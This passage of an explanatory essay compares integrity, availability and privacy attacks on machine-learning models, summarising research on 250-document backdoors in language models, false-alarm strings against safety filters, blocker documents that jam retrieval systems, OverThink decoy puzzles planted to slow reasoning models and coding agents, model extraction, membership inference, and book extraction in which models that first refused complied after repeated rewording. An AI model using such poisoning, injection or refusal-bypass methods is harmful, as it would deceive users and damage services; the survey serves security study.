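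Subpopulation attacks also avoid the restriction on whose inputs an attacker can change, because the errors occur on ordinary inputs that the attacker does not modify. Jagielski and colleagues say this makes the attacks extremely stealthy. They prove that the attacks are impossible to defend against under certain assumptions, and they found that existing defences had limits in practice.

### The 250-document backdoor

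A backdoor does not fit this scale very well, because it affects hardly any naturally occurring inputs but most inputs that contain the trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, which was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

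The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 documents planted in each model's training data. They measured success by perplexity, a number that rises as text becomes harder to predict, and judged text noticeably degraded if perplexity rose by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the trigger increased perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but were about as easy to poison.

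In the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), which introduced the attack, had poisoned 0.1% of the training data, which would be about 600 times as much text for a model of that size.

Such a tiny share is consistent with Kearns and Li's limit, which concerns the error rate over all inputs. A phrase that ordinary users never type hardly affects that rate.

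Souly and colleagues call the attack a denial-of-service backdoor, but it is more clearly a violation of integrity, because the attacker chooses how the model will behave and in what situation. Legitimate users still get meaningful answers when the trigger is absent, and *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* found that the poisoned models then behaved no differently from unpoisoned ones. If the attacker types the trigger himself, no other user is denied service.

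Availability suffers if the attacker can get the trigger into somebody else's input. If the hospital's vendor uses a poisoned language model to summarise referral letters and one of the letters contains the trigger, the clinician who needs that summary gets gibberish. As with the driverless car that stops, whether the model's integrity failure becomes an availability failure depends on the system around it. Here it depends on who supplies the text that the model reads.

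The experiments are better evidence that the two goals can share a method. Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, an integrity attack that leaves the model usable for anyone who reads German. In a third experiment, they poisoned the fine-tuning (additional training on a smaller set of examples) of a Llama model so that it complied with harmful requests when the trigger appeared. In both cases, as with the gibberish, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. In the Llama experiment, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. An attacker can apparently keep the same procedure and change the behaviour the trigger produces.

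It is unclear how many of these backdoors would survive in a finished product. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors persist through the safety training that usually follows, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. They also did not establish whether more complicated behaviour would require more documents.

### False alarms in safety filters

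A backdoor that makes a model output gibberish denies service only if someone supplies the trigger, and the dictionary attack does so only if the user relies on the spam filter. In some systems, an integrity attack denies service more directly because the model's wrong decision is itself a refusal to serve the user.

Many chatbots have a safety filter that checks requests and rejects harmful ones. A jailbreak that gets a harmful request past the filter causes a false negative. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) searched for short strings that cause false positives, making the filter reject harmless requests when the strings are added to them. For filters whose parameters the attacker knows, they adapted a search algorithm from earlier work on jailbreaks and changed its target response.

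Adding strings of about 30 characters to safe requests caused Llama Guard 3, an openly available filter, to reject over 97% of them. Strings at random positions in the request were less effective, but they worked better on each new version of the filter, blocking 53.5% of safe requests on the first Llama Guard, 79.6% on the second and 83.5% on the third. The best attack on GPT-4o, whose parameters are secret, blocked under 16% of safe requests.

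As with the spam filter, swapping the labels does not make the two attacks equivalent, because a jailbreaker changes his own request while an attacker who wants false alarms has to change the victim's. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the attacker could use a security flaw or a phishing message to tamper with the template that the victim's software adds to every request. Someone who can rewrite files on another person's computer has many other ways to deny them service. Zhang and colleagues argue that this attack is less conspicuous than shutting the program down, which is true but makes it a fairly specialised threat.

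An attacker who can poison fine-tuning data does not need access to the victim's computer. With 10 poisoned examples, GPT-3.5 refused 57.4% of safe requests. With 20 examples and a trigger, the rate rose to 77.8%, but the attacker must then also get the trigger into the victim's requests. The corresponding rates for GPT-4o were much lower, at 2.3% and 12.5%. Both models are now old, so these figures are mainly evidence that the attack can work.

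### Jamming a retrieval system

Some systems routinely let outsiders contribute to other people's inputs. In retrieval-augmented generation, which Microsoft 365 Copilot uses, a program finds documents relevant to the user's question and adds them to the language model's input. If the collection includes web pages or customer reviews, anyone who can publish one can supply part of that input.

In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) stopped a system from answering chosen questions by adding one "blocker" document per question to a collection of millions. The system retrieved the blocker along with genuine documents, usually four, and the model then declined to answer, citing, for instance, a lack of information or a possible safety risk. A restaurant owner could use such an attack to keep bad reviews out of automated summaries.

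The experiments covered six open models, two document collections, two retrieval methods and three kinds of refusal. They used 100 questions from each collection and counted only those that the system had answered before the attack. The main method, which needs no inside knowledge of the system, blocked between 28% and 73% of these questions, depending on the combination. Blockers designed for one model rarely worked on another. In a test of commercial models with only ten questions each, blockers designed for each model stopped three answers from GPT-4o-mini, three from Gemini 1.5 Flash and one from GPT-4o.

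A refusal of this kind violates integrity and availability at once, because the attacker has chosen the output and the user has not received an answer. The loss of availability doesn't depend on how a downstream system or user reacts to the output. Shafran and colleagues note that a refusal is also stealthier than a false answer, because it contains no claim to check and language models often decline to answer even when no one is attacking them.

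The number of inputs affected is a poor guide to the attack's goal here. The system retrieved each blocker only for its target question, so each attack affected a single input, but it was still a denial of service for the person who asked that question.

### Targets, methods, defences and consequences

These attacks all act on a system's output, but the integrity and availability goals overlap completely only when that output is a decision to serve or refuse someone. A diagnostic model makes no such decision. If an attacker changes its predicted probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the clinician still receives an answer on time, and the attack harms only its correctness.

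Attacks on retrieval systems directly test whether the two goals can share a method, meaning the same search procedure and the same permitted changes. PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack, planted documents that made a system give false answers. Shafran and colleagues used its way of writing documents to cause refusals instead, and limited the attacker to one document. The adapted attack blocked between 1% and 53% of questions, and did worse than their own method in nearly every combination tested. The same method can therefore serve both goals, but it doesn't always work well. For safety filters, only the search procedure carries over. For SpamBayes, an attacker who poisons the training data to let spam through needs labels that he probably can't get.

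The evidence on defences gives less support for pairing integrity with availability. Nelson and colleagues tested a defence that measures how much each new email harms the filter's accuracy and removes the most harmful ones before training. In a preliminary experiment, it caught every dictionary-attack email without discarding any ordinary spam. It could not distinguish focused-attack emails from ordinary ones, because an email aimed at one future message barely affects performance on existing mail. Both attacks target availability, so the defence's success depended on how many inputs the attack affected. A focused attack on integrity would presumably escape it for the same reason.

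Other defences help with one goal at the expense of the other. In the example with ten messages, a defender can undo either attack by moving the cut-off 2.5 points in the same direction as the scores. But if he doesn't know about the attack, making the filter stricter lets through less spam and blocks more legitimate mail. Language models seem to show a similar trade-off. Shafran and colleagues found that models with higher scores on an existing safety benchmark tended to be easier to jam, probably because the benchmark partly rewards reluctance to answer. Zhang and colleagues tested two published jailbreak defences against their false-alarm attack. The defences made the attack less successful, but the filters then caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and rejected over 10% of safe ones, even when nobody was attacking.

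Success at one goal often leads to success at the other, usually after a delay and through someone's reaction. Nelson and colleagues suggest that a spammer would use the dictionary attack, even if he has no interest in blocking legitimate mail for its own sake, because a user who keeps losing real messages will turn the filter off and then receive all the spam. The attack on the traffic monitor works in the other direction, causing false negatives in order to let through a flood that makes part of the network unavailable. However, the German-speaking backdoor causes no loss of service, and a resource attack, which only makes a correct answer late or computationally demanding, need not involve a wrong output.

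## Which availability attacks have no integrity counterpart?

Resource attacks are the clearest candidates, since they can leave every answer correct. They are possible because some inputs take more computation than others of the same size.

### Why some inputs take more computation

Most of the variation comes from four features of neural networks and the hardware they run on.

- Activation sparsity: many networks replace every negative intermediate value with zero. Multiplying by zero gives zero, so some chips skip those multiplications. An input that produces fewer zeros leaves the chip with more to do.
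- Number of tokens: a translation model generates one token at a time and repeats its computation until it produces an end marker, so a longer output takes more work. Unfamiliar words also split into more input tokens. "Athazagoraphobia" makes four tokens, but with one letter mistyped it makes seven.
- Early exits: some networks can stop at an intermediate layer once they are confident enough. If most scans leave a 12-layer network after layer 4, an attacker who keeps the confidence low can triple the work.
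- Reasoning traces: a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and the number of steps depends on the input. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such models may generate long, repetitive reasoning even for 2 + 3.

Attacks on sparsity and early exits can do only limited damage, because at worst the chip performs every multiplication and the network runs every layer. Text generation has no such limit unless the operator sets one, so attacks on it can be much larger.

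### Sponge examples

In *Sponge Examples* (2020), Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues described what they believed to be the first denial-of-service attack on the machine-learning part of a system. They used a genetic algorithm to find inputs that take a lot of energy or time to process. The algorithm measures the energy or time each candidate takes, keeps the highest tenth and recombines them.

These inputs made one English-to-German translation model use 28 times as much energy as ordinary text of the same length did, and take 24 times as long. Random strings also worked fairly well, raising energy use in one language-comprehension task to 13.5 times the level for ordinary text, compared with 26.6 times for the optimised inputs. Image classifiers were much harder to attack because they usually process images of a fixed size. The attacker could exploit only sparsity, which raised energy use by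 1% to 3%.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested Microsoft's commercial translation service. Inputs of only 50 characters raised its response time from about 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds. They sent one request at a time, so the test shows how much work a request can cause, but not that an attacker could have taken the service down.

Later papers disagree about whether sponge examples leave the answer intact. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) describes them as preserving the model's predicted class, but the searches in *Sponge Examples* maximise energy use or latency and do not require a correct answer. Microsoft's service turned some of the 50-character inputs into translations thousands of characters long. It reported a confidence above 0.9 for its sponge translations, but a translation that long is very unlikely to be right.

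Sponge poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with training, is a clearer example. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) used it to raise a model's energy use and delay on every input, and could almost cancel the benefit of specialised chips. According to *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023), the loss of accuracy is too small to notice.

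### Slowing down reasoning models

*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that is meant to leave the model's answer unchanged. The attacker plants a decoy puzzle in a web page or file that an application will retrieve. When a user asks an ordinary question, the model solves the puzzle in its hidden reasoning before answering. The best decoys have many small steps that the model can check, and they need not be hard for people. Three reasoning models averaged about 21,000 tokens on a Sudoku puzzle but about 8,900 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

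The main experiment covered nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral. The questions came from SQuAD (short Wikipedia passages), FreshQA (general facts) and MuSR (multi-step puzzles based on stories).

| Model | Questions | Reasoning tokens, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | SQuAD | 160 → 7,440 (46×) | 100% → 100% |
| o1 | FreshQA | 570 → 7,150 (13×) | 91% → 95% |
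| GPT-5 | FreshQA | 560 → 3,610 (6×) | 84% → 80% |
| Claude 3.7 | MuSR murder mysteries | 670 → 1,810 (2.7×) | 80% → 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MuSR team allocation | 440 → 600 (1.4×) | 56% → 54% |

Kumar and colleagues say that the attack maintains accuracy across all models and datasets. This is nearly true for SQuAD, where the only large change was Grok's fall from 100% to 90%. It is less true for MuSR, where accuracy fell in 21 of 27 comparisons (nine models on three types of puzzle). The average change over all 27 was a drop of about 3 percentage points. Each comparison seems to use only 50 questions, so a single result is weak evidence, but random variation alone would probably not produce so many drops.

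Newer models did not resist the attack better. GPT-5 and the older o3-mini both normally used about 560 reasoning tokens on FreshQA, but under attack o3-mini used about 2,200 and GPT-5 about 3,600. Kumar and colleagues later tested three coding agents by planting decoys in the instruction files such agents read. Reasoning tokens rose 2.8-fold in Claude Code, 4.3-fold in Codex and 12.7-fold in OpenCode, and the finished programs still passed every test.

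### A tenfold increase on a busy server

Who pays for the extra tokens depends on the contract. With a flat subscription, it is the provider. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the cost of a request as

cost ≈ κ × (input tokens + reasoning tokens + answer tokens)

where κ is the cost of processing one token. Suppose a server can process 120,000 tokens a minute, and an ordinary request has 100 input tokens, 1,000 reasoning tokens and 100 answer tokens. The server can then complete 100 requests a minute. An attack that multiplies the reasoning tokens by ten raises the total for a request from 1,200 to 10,200, or 8.5 times as many.

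| Share of requests attacked | Requests completed per minute | Unattacked requests completed per minute | Share of tokens spent on attacked requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| 1% | 93 | 92 | 8% |
| 10% | 57 | 51 | 49% |
| 50% | 21 | 11 | 89% |
| 100% | 12 | 0 | 100% |

The effect on users depends on how busy the server is. If 50 requests arrive each minute and 10% are attacks, the server can still keep up, and the only effect is that it processes 75% more tokens. If 80 arrive, it falls behind by about 23 requests a minute. After an hour, almost 1,400 requests are waiting, and anyone who sends a new one waits 24 minutes, even if their own request is ordinary.

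Kumar and colleagues give a price of $270 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5 Pro, so 9,000 extra reasoning tokens would cost $2.43 per request.

A simulation by Liu and colleagues gave similar results. They trained a language model to write short, natural-sounding prompts that cause very long reasoning, then mixed some of these prompts with simple factual questions on a simulated server. With responses limited to about 32,000 tokens, replacing 10% of requests with attacks cut ordinary throughput from 8.5 to 4.3 requests a minute. The attacks took up 64% of computing time, and 21% when they made up only 1% of requests. *RECUR* (2026), which drives models into reasoning loops, reports that token throughput fell by about 90% in a separate simulation.

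### Resource attacks and evasion compared

Unlike evasion, which targets the content of a model's output, a resource attack targets the amount of computation. An attack that changes only a model's speed therefore does not fit well with Papernot and colleagues' view that integrity and availability attacks both concern the model's outputs.

On a broad definition of integrity, *OverThink* violates it even when the model's answer is correct, because the attack is a form of prompt injection and so influences the model's behaviour. Some versions also make the model add a harmless word to the answer. Sponge poisoning is a better example of an availability attack with no integrity counterpart once the model is in use, because the model gives almost the same answers but uses more energy. The attacker still has to tamper with the model's training.

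The search methods overlap in part. As Papernot and colleagues recount, early work on adversarial images used a standard optimisation algorithm called L-BFGS to find small changes that produce a wrong label. Shumailov and colleagues used the same algorithm on image classifiers to maximise

‖a₁‖ + ‖a₂‖ + … + ‖a_L‖

where ‖a₁‖ measures the size of the activations in the first layer and L is the number of layers. Larger activations generally mean fewer zeros to skip. This is close to the exchange of one score for another that Biggio and Roli's formula allows, but the permitted inputs differ. An adversarial image usually has to resemble a real one, while a sponge example can be nonsense.

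Resource attacks also take longer to test when they work well. In evasion, checking whether an altered image has changed a classifier's label takes about the same time whether or not the attack worked. Liu and colleagues found that running the target model to completion took 23 seconds for a weak prompt and 191 seconds for a strong one. To avoid these full runs, they trained a small program to predict the length of the reasoning in about 0.2 milliseconds. The attack on robots in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) similarly ranks candidates by the first 32 tokens of output.

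Defences overlap even less. A test of accuracy would not have revealed the 46-fold increase on SQuAD, since o1 answered every question correctly with and without the attack. Nelson and colleagues' defence for spam filters discards training emails that harm accuracy, so it would probably miss sponge poisoning for the same reason. Three detectors of harmful or injected prompts also failed to flag *OverThink*, and a combined check of prompts and early output caught only 1.6% of Liu and colleagues' attacks.

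Limits on computation are partly effective. Shumailov and colleagues proposed measuring how much energy or time ordinary inputs take and stopping any request that uses far more. Limiting the number of requests is not enough, because a single request can use so much computation. In the simulation by Liu and colleagues, a limit of about 4,000 tokens per response reduced the loss of ordinary throughput from 50% to 28.5%.

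A token limit is hard to set because some legitimate questions need long answers. One model that Liu and colleagues tested used about 1,400 tokens on simple factual questions, 12,700 on competition mathematics and 19,700 on one set of attack prompts. A limit of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens would cut off a typical competition problem, and a limit high enough for most of them would also let through much of the attack. If the decoy is in a document that an innocent user needs, the limit protects everybody else but may leave that user with no answer. Lowering the reasoning effort is less disruptive but also less effective. Under attack, o1 used about 10,200 tokens at its high setting and 4,900 at its low setting, and the lower figure was still 14 times its normal amount.

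An attack that succeeds against availability does not generally succeed against integrity, or vice versa. The slow translation server does not mistranslate other people's text, and a misclassified scan takes about as long to process as any other. Early-exit networks are an exception, since Kumar and colleagues report that attacks on them reduce accuracy as well as speed. Systems with deadlines are another. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that a delay in a car's vision system could cause a crash, because a correct description of the road is of little use if it arrives too late.

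### Prompt answers that are useless

The reverse case is a system that replies at once with answers nobody can use. Papernot and colleagues count this as a loss of availability, but an older scheme separates availability from usefulness. According to LibreTexts' *Models of Security*, Donn Parker proposed in 1998 to add authenticity, possession (control over the information) and utility (usefulness) to the classical triad. Parker's *Toward a New Framework for Information Security* gives separate examples of the loss of availability and the loss of utility.

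The usual example of lost utility is an encrypted file whose owner has lost the key. The file is still on the disk, so it is available, but no one can use it. One could argue that an owner who can't read the file has effectively lost access to it. The distinction between availability and utility is easier to defend for a model, because its speed and usefulness can fail independently and for different reasons.

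Parker's terms are clearer for resource attacks, which reduce availability but leave utility intact, at least until a deadline passes. They are also clearer for poisoning that ruins a model's answers, which reduces utility but leaves availability intact. The definition from Papernot and colleagues is more convenient for a retrieval system that an attacker has jammed, because it puts the system's refusal to answer under a single label. In Parker's terms, the refusal could be a loss of availability (the user can't reach the information in the documents) or of utility (the reply is useless).

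The choice also affects what an operator measures. Suppose the hospital sends 1,000 scans and needs each result within ten minutes (illustrative figures). One attack slows the server, and another degrades the model.

| | Slow server | Deteriorated model |
|---|---|---|
| Results that arrive within ten minutes | 700 | 1,000 |
| Share of results that are correct | 94.5% | 66.2% |
| Correct results within ten minutes | about 662 | 662 |

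An operator who defines availability as meaningful output when users need it would track the bottom row. That is probably the best single measure of what the hospital gets, but it is the same for both attacks, which need different remedies. The slow server needs more capacity or a limit on computation, while the deteriorated model needs retraining. An operator who follows Parker's scheme would track the upper two rows separately. Many operators watch only response times and would not notice the deteriorated model.

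Kumar and colleagues tested a defence against *OverThink* in which another language model removed irrelevant text from retrieved documents. When the attacker had woven the decoy into the document's own content, the filter brought reasoning tokens down to slightly below their normal level, so an operator who measured only tokens would have concluded that the defence worked. But accuracy roughly halved, because the filter could remove useful information along with the decoy.

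## How far do confidentiality and privacy attacks coincide?

Confidentiality and privacy attacks roughly coincide when the attacker extracts records from a model, but not when the attacker copies the model itself. In 2018, Papernot and colleagues paired the two goals because attacks on either expose the model and its data, and they concluded that "distinguishing the two notions is a result of the trust model". If the trust model were the only difference, a technique that violates one goal should also work against the other.

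### Who needs protection from whom?

Papernot and colleagues describe three kinds of distrust. A model's owner may distrust its users, as a firm with a model of financial markets would. Users may also distrust the owner or one another. The table applies these three kinds of distrust to the hospital and adds a final row.

| Who wants protection | From whom | What they want to protect | Name of the goal |
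|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor | Clinicians and rivals who query the model | The parameters θ | Confidentiality |
| The hospital | The vendor | The new scans that clinicians send in | Confidentiality |
| The hospital | Other hospitals that use the same model | The same new scans | Privacy |
| Patients in the training set | Anybody who queries the model | Whether their scans were in the set, and what the scans show | Privacy |
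| Patients | The hospital and the vendor | Uses of their scans that they never agreed to | None in the 2018 scheme, which does not treat patients as a party |

The second and third rows involve the same scans, but the hospital loses confidentiality if the vendor reads them and privacy if a rival hospital does. The patient probably cares more about what the scan reveals than about which organisation found out. The trust model is useful for identifying who might attack whom, but it is a rather arbitrary way to name goals.

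A single attack can breach both confidentiality and privacy. An outsider who extracts a patient's scan from a model trained on it obtains data the vendor wanted to keep secret and violates the patient's privacy.

### Copying a model with equations

Model extraction is easiest to follow for a very small model. Suppose the vendor's model uses only two features, the width of a shadow on the lung in centimetres (x₁) and the patient's age in decades (x₂). It computes

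t = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

and converts t to a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). This is logistic regression, a common type of classifier. The weights w₁ and w₂ and the offset b are secret. Anyone who receives p can undo the last step, because t = ln(p/(1 − p)), so each answer gives one linear equation in the three unknown numbers.

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | t | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
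| (0, 0) | 0.0474 | −3.0 | b = −3.0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.0998 | −2.2 | w₁ + b = −2.2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.0630 | −2.7 | w₂ + b = −2.7 |

The rival subtracts and gets w₁ = 0.8, w₂ = 0.3 and b = −3. For a 70-year-old with a 2 cm shadow, his copy computes t = 0.7 and a probability of 67%, the same as the vendor's server.

A model with d weights and one offset has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough if none of the equations follows from the others. If the third query had been (2, 0), the answer would have been t = −1.4, which the first two equations already imply, and w₂ would still be unknown. Random queries almost never produce a redundant equation like this.

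In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) copied logistic regression models trained on six datasets, using 41 queries per model on average and 113 at most. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested, and their predicted probabilities differed by less than one part in a billion. The number of queries depends on the number of features, not the number of training records, so a model trained on about 34,000 census records has only 109 unknown parameters. At the prices Google then charged, each copy would have cost less than 10 cents.

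Neural networks were harder to copy. Copying one small network with 2,225 parameters took 11,125 queries, and the copy then gave the same answer as the original on 99.96% of test inputs. Tramèr and colleagues also copied models hosted by Amazon and BigML, using their own accounts to avoid attacking a real victim. Their attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries when a service returned only the predicted class, without a probability.

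At five queries per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters would take 35 billion queries, which would cost about $17.5 million at Google's minimum price in 2016. Solving the equations would also be far harder than for a small network.

### The last layer of a language model

An attacker may still be able to recover part of a large model. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) recovered the final layer of two of OpenAI's commercial language models.

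A language model turns the text so far into a list of h numbers, called the hidden state. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix W to produce one score for each of the l tokens in the model's vocabulary. l is much larger than h. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, for example, h is 4,096 and l is 32,000.

An attacker can use this to find h. Suppose h were 2 and the vocabulary had five tokens. The responses would be lists of five scores, each a weighted sum of the same two fixed lists, the columns of W. After seeing two responses that aren't multiples of each other, the attacker could write any third one as a combination of them. In general, the attacker sends many random prompts and counts how many of the responses are linearly independent, a number that stops growing at h.

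With enough responses, the attacker can also reconstruct W, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. No set of queries can determine this change, because the earlier layers could use different coordinates and the model would give exactly the same answers.

No commercial service returned all the scores directly. Some returned the probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let users raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose, which allowed Carlini and colleagues to work out the full list of scores. For under $20, they extracted the whole last layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models, which have hidden sizes of 1,024 and 2,048. For under $200, they found the hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo, and they estimated that extracting its last layer would cost less than $2,000.

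OpenAI had approved the extraction beforehand and confirmed that it worked, and the team then deleted the data. OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the attack harder or more expensive. The attack on those services is therefore mainly of historical interest, although researchers have continued to develop the mathematics behind it. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) examines what the same kind of response reveals about the layer beneath.

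The last layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA, it has 131 million parameters, about 2% of the total. OpenAI had kept details such as the width of gpt-3.5-turbo secret, partly for competitive reasons, so learning the width was a breach of confidentiality. But it revealed nothing about anyone whose writing was in the training data.

### Distillation

A competitor may not need the model's parameters θ. Carlini and colleagues distinguish attacks that aim for fidelity, where the copy matches the original on every input, from attacks that aim for accuracy, where the copy is about as good as the original at some task. A competitor can achieve the second aim through distillation, by collecting the original model's answers to many inputs and training a new model on them.

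Developers routinely train smaller models on the outputs of their own larger ones. As Papernot and colleagues explain, the large model labels data with probabilities, and a smaller model trained on those labels keeps much of the accuracy but needs little enough computation to run on a phone. The rival who borrows a clinician's account and trains on the answers uses essentially the same procedure without the vendor's permission. With a language model, the labels are the written answers.

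The new model can have a different structure from the old one, so the attacker doesn't need to solve equations to recover the original parameters. However, this method takes many queries. Papernot and colleagues put the number needed to reconstruct a model from its answers at about the size of the original training set. These queries may look like ordinary use, which makes them harder for a provider to block than the random inputs of an equation-solving attack.

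Distillation is a less effective way to obtain private data than stealing the parameters θ. The new model is trained on the old model's answers without access to its training records, so information about a memorised record can pass to the new model only if those answers reveal something about the record.

### Membership inference

A clinician who wants to know whether an acquaintance's scan was in the training set has a different problem. Models usually do better on examples they trained on, so a low loss on the scan suggests that the model trained on it. But an easy scan has a low loss even if the model never trained on it.

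Strong attacks correct for this with reference models, which the attacker trains on similar data, some with the record in question and some without it. He then checks which group the target model resembles. Suppose the loss on the acquaintance's scan is normally distributed in both groups, with a mean of 0.2 in the reference models that trained on it, a mean of 0.5 in the others, and a standard deviation of 0.1 in each. If the vendor's model has a loss of 0.25, that value is about 20 times as likely for a model that trained on the scan as for one that didn't. If the odds were even beforehand, the probability that the scan was in the training set is now about 95%.

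Strong membership inference attacks on language models used to require too much compute to test properly, because each reference model is itself a language model. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 reference models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, on text from the web. They generally used 128 of these models for each attack.

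They measured success by AUC, the probability that the attack gives a randomly chosen member a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Among models trained once on the usual amount of text for their size, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The largest model's was only 0.553. An AUC of 0.7 corresponds to a gap of about three-quarters of a standard deviation between the average scores of members and non-members, so the two sets of scores mostly overlap. In the invented example with the scan, the averages are three standard deviations apart.

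The attack worked better when a model trained on the same text more than once. For one 44-million-parameter model, training twice on half the text instead of once on all of it raised the attack's AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. For a larger model, the AUC reached 0.797 after ten passes. A hospital's vendor could be more vulnerable than a language-model company because it has far less data and may train on it many times, though these experiments tested only text.

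Earlier papers reported AUCs of about 0.8 for membership inference attacks on language models. Hayes and colleagues explain that those tests often used text published after the model's training date as the non-members, so an attack could do well just by recognising newer text. The conference version of their paper, *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, adds that many of the attacks' decisions about individual records are statistically no different from a coin flip, because they depend on randomness in the training run.

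These results suggest that membership inference is a fairly weak threat to people whose text was in a large web collection. The attacker could train 128 similar models, which few outsiders could do for a commercial system. However, the largest model tested had 1 billion parameters, and attack success did not rise or fall steadily with model size, so the results may not hold for much larger models.

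### Detecting a record without recovering it

Hayes and colleagues tested whether the records whose presence an attacker can detect are also the ones he can extract, using a model with 140 million parameters. They took the 1,000 records that their attack rated most likely to be members of the training set. Of these, 713 were members, compared with about 500 expected from guessing, since half of all the candidates were members. They then gave the model the first 50 tokens of each record and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50.

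None of the 713 could be extracted with a meaningful probability. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success, or one chance in 100,000 per attempt.

Membership inference and extraction both count as attacks on privacy, but they seem to have less in common than that label suggests. Membership inference relies on training having changed a sentence's probability, while extraction requires the probability itself to be high. Suppose training on a sentence raises the probability that a model completes it from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻²⁸. An attacker with good reference models could notice the hundredfold increase, but nobody would ever see the model write the sentence.

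### Extracting books

The clearest recent evidence of extraction from commercial models involves books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract thirteen books from four models in August and September 2025. Eleven of the books were under US copyright and two were in the public domain.

The team gave each model the opening words of a book, and no other text from it, and asked the model to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, but complied after the team tried many variants of the request. If the continuation roughly matched the book, the team kept asking for more until the model refused, reached the end or used up the budget.

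The researchers measured success as the share of the book reproduced in long passages that matched it almost word for word and in the right order, with at least 100 matching words each. Such passages are very unlikely to occur by chance. As a check, the researchers tried to extract a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and every attempt failed.

The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were as follows.

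| Model | Share of the book extracted | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The team used different settings for each model, so the table is not a ranking. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but it may have memorised more.

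Extraction also worked unusually well on *Harry Potter*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94% of four books (*Harry Potter*, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*), but most of the experiments on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, and extraction failed on one book with all four models. Ahmed and colleagues had mostly chosen books that another model was already known to have memorised heavily. Famous books probably appear many times in the training data, whereas a patient's record might appear once.

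*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning brings out verbatim recall of copyrighted books. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into the full text of books, then tested them on books left out of the fine-tuning. The study covered 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors.

These experiments extracted training data without invading anyone's privacy, since the text of *1984* is not private information about George Orwell. The text is hardly confidential either, since bookshops sell it. The publisher objects to the copying. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) observes that training commercial systems on copyrighted works has made memorisation a legal question as well as a technical one. A German court has found that both the extracted text and its encoding in a model can infringe copyright, though the ruling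 is under appeal. Two American judgments held that training can be fair use, but noted that the plaintiffs had not shown convincing evidence of copies in the models' output.

When an attacker extracts the text of a published book from a model, the company that trained the model loses the secret that the book was in its training data. The extraction can therefore breach the company's confidentiality and infringe the publisher's copyright without violating anyone's privacy. Using the same procedure to extract a patient's letter to her doctor would violate her privacy.

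### Shared targets and methods

Papernot and colleagues treat the model and its data as one target, which suits some types of model better than others. The census model's 109 parameters are too few to contain tens of thousands of records, so someone who copies it gets very little information about any individual. But kernel logistic regression, a less common type of classifier, stores some of its training examples and compares each new input with them, so those examples are effectively parameters. Tramèr and colleagues built one that stored 20 images of handwritten digits. Solving its equations gave them both the weights and recognisable versions of the images, so the same calculation breached confidentiality and privacy.

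Large language models fall somewhere in between. Their parameters encode some training texts almost completely and leave hardly any trace of others.

The attacks also share a method in that they all use permitted queries, but they mostly fail the earlier, stricter test, which requires the same search procedure with only the attacker's score changed. To copy a model, an attacker sends inputs of almost any kind and solves for θ. For membership inference, he needs the record itself, one measurement of its loss, and a set of reference models. The book experiments started with the first words of a text and needed hundreds of follow-up requests. An attacker who is good at one of these would have to start almost from scratch on the others.

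### Does stealing a model make privacy attacks easier?

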